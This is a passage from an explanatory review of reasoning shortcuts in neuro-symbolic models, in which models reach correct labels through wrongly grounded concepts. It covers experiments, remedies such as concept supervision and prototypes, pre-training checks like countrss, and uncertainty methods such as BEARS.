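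Umili and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds the shortcuts a specification would allow even if the agent had seen every possible sequence of events. With five symbols (the four objects and "empty cell"), there are 5^5 = 3,125 ways to map symbols to symbols. On average, 27.3 of these mappings fitted the simpler tasks and 6 fitted the tasks that also included things to avoid, including the correct mapping each time. They call these numbers relatively low, but the 2026 overview, which Umili co-wrote, calls them extremely high. The numbers are a small share of all mappings, but one wrong mapping that fits the task is enough for a shortcut.

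One of their example tasks is to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. The agent can permute these three symbols in six ways, and can read the gem and the empty cell each as either a gem or an empty cell, so 6 × 4 = 24 mappings fit the task. In some of them, "lava" means the pickaxe and "pickaxe" means the lava. If someone later told such an agent to fetch the pickaxe and never touch lava, it would go to the lava and avoid the pickaxe, and still satisfy the specification as it had learned to read it.

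That last step is an inference from the symmetry of the task. Umili and colleagues ran their experiments on single tasks, in which their agents earned almost as much reward as agents given the true meanings. The overview also says these shortcuts do no harm in a single task, because the agent still distinguishes everything the task requires, but that they can harm transfer to new tasks.

Reasoning shortcuts also resemble specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its objective in a way its designers did not want. This comparison is an inference too, and only a partial one. Specification gaming usually shows in the system's behaviour, for example when a game-playing agent collects points without finishing the race. A model with a reasoning shortcut behaves as intended during training, so watching it then would not reveal the problem.

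### How far the argument extends to language models

The proofs about shortcuts concern models with a named set of concepts and a separate step that derives the label from them, and a language model has neither by default. Marconato and colleagues expect its broad training to help with grounding, because matching huge numbers of images with captions probably requires a model to distinguish elementary concepts such as colour and shape. But they warn that such models can get basic visual concepts wrong.

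They cite "symbol hallucinations" as the closest analogue to a reasoning shortcut. By their description, these occur when a language model, prompted to produce concepts and a program for solving a task, invents badly grounded symbols that still lead to accurate answers. They attribute the idea to Stein and colleagues' *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025).

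Stein and colleagues also compared Scallop, a neuro-symbolic system trained on each task, with a method that prompts Google's Gemini model to extract the symbols and then runs a program on them. They took the problems that only Scallop got right and checked its intermediate symbols where annotations existed. Scallop's advantage came overwhelmingly from incorrect symbols that happened to produce the correct answer. In one case, both systems misjudged the size of an object, but Scallop still answered correctly because the program ignored the object it had misread.

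Here the trained neuro-symbolic model produced the hallucinated symbols, so the result is better evidence for ordinary reasoning shortcuts than for shortcuts in language models. The result also covers only problems selected because Scallop succeeded and prompting failed, so it can't show which system has better symbols overall.

Marconato and colleagues leave open whether language models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. Symbol hallucinations don't arise from ambiguity in a fixed set of rules, and the counting formula can't be applied without fixed rules and a list of intended concepts. They expect that answering the question will require extending the theory.

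## How often shortcuts occur and whether they can be removed or detected

A shortcut that fits the data perfectly might still never occur in practice. Many solutions usually fit a neural network's training data, and training finds some kinds more often than others. If training favoured the intended concepts, the huge number of possible shortcuts would hardly matter.

### What training finds

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues measured how often models learn shortcuts on two tasks whose training data contained every combination of concepts. One task was to say whether an odd number of three bits were 1, and the other was to add two handwritten digits. They trained each of three neuro-symbolic systems repeatedly until they had 30 models that fitted the labels almost perfectly. All the models learned a shortcut on the bit task, as did 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of the Semantic Loss models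 and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks models on the addition task.

When they forced the models to process each bit or digit separately, the share fell to zero on both tasks. The counting formula predicts this for digit addition. It also predicts this for the three bits if the same function processes each one, because flipping all three turns an odd number of 1s into an even number.

Training can also lead to a shortcut when only one is available. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a network on exclusive-or with two images of 0 or 1. The network read each image separately, so its only possible shortcut was to flip both digits. All 20 runs learned to predict the labels, but 11 learned the shortcut, close to the 10 expected by chance.

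Processing each digit separately is not enough to prevent shortcuts when some digit combinations are missing from the data. Marconato and colleagues also trained the three systems on MNIST-EvenOdd, which contains only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The systems scored between 85% and 99% on the sums but at most 0.3% on the digits. Random guessing would get about 10% of the digits right, so the models had learned specific wrong readings of them.

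*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to other kinds of model. The suite, rsbench, includes Kand-Logic, where the model decides whether pictures of coloured shapes follow the same pattern, and SDD-OIA, a simulated version of the BDD-OIA driving data. The table gives F1 scores averaged over ten runs.

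| Model | EvenOdd labels | EvenOdd concepts | Kand-Logic labels | Kand-Logic concepts | SDD-OIA labels | SDD-OIA concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
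| Network using CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

The concept bottleneck model had some concept annotations, which helps explain its better concept scores. The last two models have no explicit concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues extracted them afterwards with a probing method that can add noise. Building on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, did not produce good concepts here.

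In a test of the ambulance scenario using the simulator, DeepProbLog's label score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 under the emergency rules. The score of the ordinary network, which has no rules to replace, fell further, from 0.93 to 0.47, so wrong concepts are probably not the only reason that models do badly in this test.

On the real dashcam images of BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog scored 71% on actions and 39% on concepts. For some actions, it gave every scene the same combination of concepts. But an extractor trained on full concept annotations reached only 60% on concepts, so scenes that are hard to read or badly annotated account for much of the error. The 21-point gap between the two concept scores is a better estimate of how much the missing annotations lowered DeepProbLog's score.

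These results answer the objection for the tasks tested, since models often learned shortcuts when the tasks allowed them. They don't show how common shortcuts are in deployed systems, because none of the experiments examined such a system and researchers chose most of the tasks for the shortcuts they allow.

### Remedies and where they fail

The most direct remedy is concept supervision. If annotations cover every concept in every combination, only the intended interpretation of the concepts fits. Annotation takes labour, and the supervision can slightly reduce accuracy on the task itself. On BDD-OIA, it raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39% to 61% but lowered its action score from 71% to 68%. Supervision failed for left turns because annotators had often marked the relevant concepts as absent when they were present.

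Reconstruction and an entropy penalty are two remedies that need no annotations. In reconstruction, the model must redraw its input. DeepProbLog's developers used the entropy penalty against collapse, but it can backfire when some concept values are rare in the data, because it favours using all values equally often. Marconato and colleagues tried both remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, alone and with annotations for some of the digits. All the models processed the digits separately. The table gives concept scores in per cent.

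| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Some annotations | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty and annotations | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No remedy worked on its own for any system, but combining the entropy penalty with annotations nearly solved the problem for two of them. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the Semantic Loss did worse because it predicts labels with an extra neural layer, which gives it more freedom. On BDD-OIA, the entropy penalty alone raised the concept score from 39% to 48%.

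Another remedy is to train one extractor on several tasks, so that its concepts have to satisfy all the rules at once. Whether this helps depends on what the second task adds. In the earlier training set, with the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, sixty readings of the four images fit. If the second task is to determine whether the first digit is greater than the second, five readings of the first pair and three of the second remain. That leaves fifteen combined readings, fourteen of them wrong. If the second task is instead to compute the product, each pair can only be read correctly or in reverse order, which leaves four combined readings.

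In an experiment with a few digit pairs, training on both the sum and the product raised the concept scores of all three systems to at least 98%. Training on the sum alone gave scores of about zero, and training on the product alone gave between 38% and 78%. However, a second task that uses the same concepts and constrains them differently is hard to find, and a driving dataset does not come with one.

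Developers can also make concept annotation cheaper by using a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, in place of people. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole and colleagues, including Marconato, found that on some tasks these annotations differ considerably from those of experts. They also found that the concept accuracy of a model trained on them is a poor guide to other measures of concept quality. Someone still has to check whether the labels, such as "pedestrian", match the intended concepts.

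### Anchoring concepts to a few examples

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, are more optimistic about how few annotations are enough. Their network turns each image into a point in a mathematical space. For each concept, they average the points of a few labelled examples to get a prototype, and the probability of the concept depends on how close a new image lies to it:

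p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ_c′ exp(−‖z − m_c′‖²)

Here z is the point for image x, m_c is the prototype of concept c, and the sum runs over all competing concepts. During training, the rules still push each image towards concepts that give the right label, but nearby prototypes pull more strongly than distant ones. An ordinary network has no such pull on its unlabelled images.

They prove that one labelled example per concept can exclude as many deterministic shortcuts as labelling every occurrence of that concept. The proof assumes that the points are separable, meaning that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype and different concepts have different prototypes. This assumption already excludes shortcuts that merge concepts, such as reading both pedestrians and red lights as "red light". The prototypes may still have the wrong names, which one labelled example per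 concept can correct.

Their experiments suggest that training can come close to this condition on simple images. On MNIST-EvenOdd, with one labelled image per digit, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 0.04 to 0.96. Pretraining an ordinary network on the same images, plus more than 150 altered copies, gave only 0.55. On Kand-Logic, prototypes raised the score from 0.25 to 0.94, but pretraining reached 0.91, so most of the gain there came from the labelled examples. The score fell to 0.65 when one concept had no example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

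The method helped much less with real driving scenes. With 126 annotated BDD-OIA images, it raised the concept score only from 0.08 to 0.16. It did reduce the merging of concepts, lowering the collapse score from 0.82 to 0.35.

The digit results also proved less stable in later work. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, reran the prototype method with the Semantic Loss on MNIST-EvenOdd. It got 85% of concepts right on average, where Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98%, and some runs learned shortcuts. Their own version keeps a list of concept combinations that fit each label, weights them by closeness to the prototypes and trains the network towards the weighted mixture. It reached 96% and varied less between runs. They leave BDD-OIA to future work, so the evidence for prototypes still comes from digits and simple shapes.

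### Checking a task before training

Developers can look for shortcuts before training a model. The countrss program in rsbench translates the rules and training examples into a logical formula whose solutions are the concept remappings that fit them, then counts these solutions with a standard solver. A count of one means that only the intended mapping fits.

For three bits and complete data, if the label is 1 only when all the bits are 1, countrss finds 6 remappings that fit the data, one for each possible order of the bits. For exclusive-or it finds 24, because the model can also flip any two bits without changing the label. With a single training example, the exclusive-or count rises to 192. The program handles every rsbench task except BDD-OIA, and uses approximate counting for the more complex ones.

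A developer can certify a task without counting its shortcuts, since a single shortcut shows that the task is unsafe. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use a solver to search for a second mapping from true to predicted concepts that satisfies the rules. If the search is complete and finds none, the rules determine the concepts. They prove that deciding whether the rules determine the concepts is coNP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. In their tests, searches capped at 10,000 mappings took less than a second, even with 21 concepts.

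Swapping each pair of concepts to see whether the rules break is a quick check for reasoning shortcuts, but Takemura and colleagues show that it can miss some. Suppose three symbols should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that each is one more than the last, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two symbols breaks a rule, but reading them as 1, 2 and 0 satisfies every rule.

A certificate also rules out shortcuts only among the mappings it covers. The theory of Takemura and colleagues covers one-to-one mappings, in which no two concepts merge. On MNIST-Half, a task with selected sums of the digits 0 to 4, they find no one-to-one shortcuts but two that merge digits. Neural networks can merge digits, and the three systems discussed above got only about 43% of the concepts right on this task. On MNIST-EvenOdd, Takemura and colleagues find 35 shortcuts, one of them one-to-one. Even perfect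 reconstruction would exclude only the other 34, which helps explain why reconstruction failed there.

When the search finds a shortcut, a repair program fixes the meaning of one concept at a time until no shortcut remains. The digit tasks needed one or two fixes. BDD-OIA needed all 21 of its concepts fixed, which amounted to specifying them by hand. That test used a few synthetic examples instead of the real training set, and more data could rule out some of the shortcuts.

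### Models that are uncertain about the right concepts

If a task allows shortcuts, developers can train several models and compare their concepts. If two models give the same correct labels but use different concepts, at least one has learned a shortcut. In the exclusive-or experiment, where about half the runs learned the shortcut, five independent runs would all agree only about 7% of the time. But agreement doesn't show that the concepts are correct, because training may lead every run to the same shortcut.

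BEARS addresses this by making the models disagree on purpose. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, aim for shortcut awareness: a model should be confident about concepts that the task determines and uncertain about those that a shortcut may have corrupted. The method has four steps:

1. Train a first model on the labels and rules.
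2. Train another on the same data, with an added reward for predicting different concepts from the models so far.
3. Repeat until there are about five to ten models.
4. Average their concept probabilities.

In step 2, the new model t maximises

log p_t(y | x; K) + γ₁ · KL( p_t(c | x) ‖ (1/t) Σ_{j≤t} p_j(c | x) ) + γ₂ · H( p_t(c | x) )

The first term rewards correct labels. KL measures how far the new model's concepts are from the average of all the models, including the new one, and H measures the new model's uncertainty. The developer sets the weights γ₁ and γ₂.

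Suppose one model reads both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", and another reads both as "pedestrian". Both read green lights correctly. The average of their predictions is certain about green lights, but for a pedestrian or a red light it gives each of those two labels a probability of 0.5. Both models stop for either object, so the average still gives the right action. It is no better at recognising pedestrians, but a user can now see which concepts not to trust.

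Marconato and colleagues measure success by calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On MNIST-Half, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error on concepts from 0.69 to 0.37, and from 0.87 to 0.38 on new sums. A standard ensemble, whose diversity term ignores the rules, reduced it only to 0.64, and to 0.77 on new sums. This suggests that the ensemble's members often made the same mistakes, and that training more models is a weak test for shortcuts.

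On BDD-OIA, the error for all concepts together fell from 0.84 to 0.58, which is still high. For the concepts behind "forward" and "stop" as a group, it fell from 0.75 to 0.14. BEARS keeps label accuracy about the same, but training time grows in proportion to the number of models. In theory, capturing all the uncertainty could take as many models as there are remappings that fit.

Researchers can also use the uncertainty to choose which objects to annotate. On the Kandinsky shapes, Marconato and colleagues started with ten annotated red squares and repeatedly requested annotations for the objects whose concepts were most uncertain. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. When they chose objects at random, or by the confidence of an ordinary DeepProbLog model, accuracy levelled off at around 75%.

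### Why one model usually can't express this uncertainty

To save computation, most single neuro-symbolic models treat concepts as independent given the image. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that such models can express uncertainty between shortcuts only in very limited cases. Averaging several models avoids this limitation.

In the exclusive-or example, suppose the model sees one image of 0 and one of 1. If it has no way to determine which is which, it should give the readings (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each. An independent model assigns probabilities to each digit separately, so it can only represent this uncertainty by making each digit equally likely to be 0 or 1. It then gives 0.25 to each of (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so half its probability goes to the wrong label. To put all its probability on the right label, it has to put all of it on one reading, which may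 be the shortcut.

In general, a model that treats concepts as independent can be uncertain only if some concepts are fixed and the others can take any combination of values without changing the label. In a driving scene, it can assign probability 1 to a red light and remain uncertain about a pedestrian. It can't be uncertain about which of the two is present, because it would then give some probability to neither being present, and therefore to "go".

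Faronius and Dos Martires argued in 2025 that independence is not a problem, citing a digit task on which an independent model learned the right concepts. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that this task has no shortcuts. Their experiments also show that a more flexible model is not enough by itself. On exclusive-or, a network that predicted both digits jointly still had a calibration error of 45% under the usual training objective. An objective that rewards spreading probability evenly over all readings that fit the label cut this to 7%.

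That objective lowered concept accuracy when the data did determine the concepts. On the task without shortcuts, a model that predicts one digit and then the other got 99.9% of concepts right with the usual objective and 88.8% with the new one. On exclusive-or, though, the new one cut the same model's calibration error from 55% to 10%. A developer would therefore need to know whether the task has shortcuts before choosing how to train, which is another use for the checks described above.

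Van Krieken and colleagues also propose diffusion models, which fill in the concepts over several steps so that later predictions can depend on earlier ones. They report significant improvements over independent models on rsbench.

*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that outputs sets of plausible concepts and labels instead of probabilities. A user chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, say 90% of the time. The method sets its thresholds on separate calibration examples, then removes concepts that lead to no label in the label set and labels that no remaining concepts support. The guarantee holds on average for new inputs that resemble the calibration examples. Developers can add these sets to a model after training, but the standard way to build the concept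 sets requires some examples with annotated concepts, which label-only training was meant to avoid.
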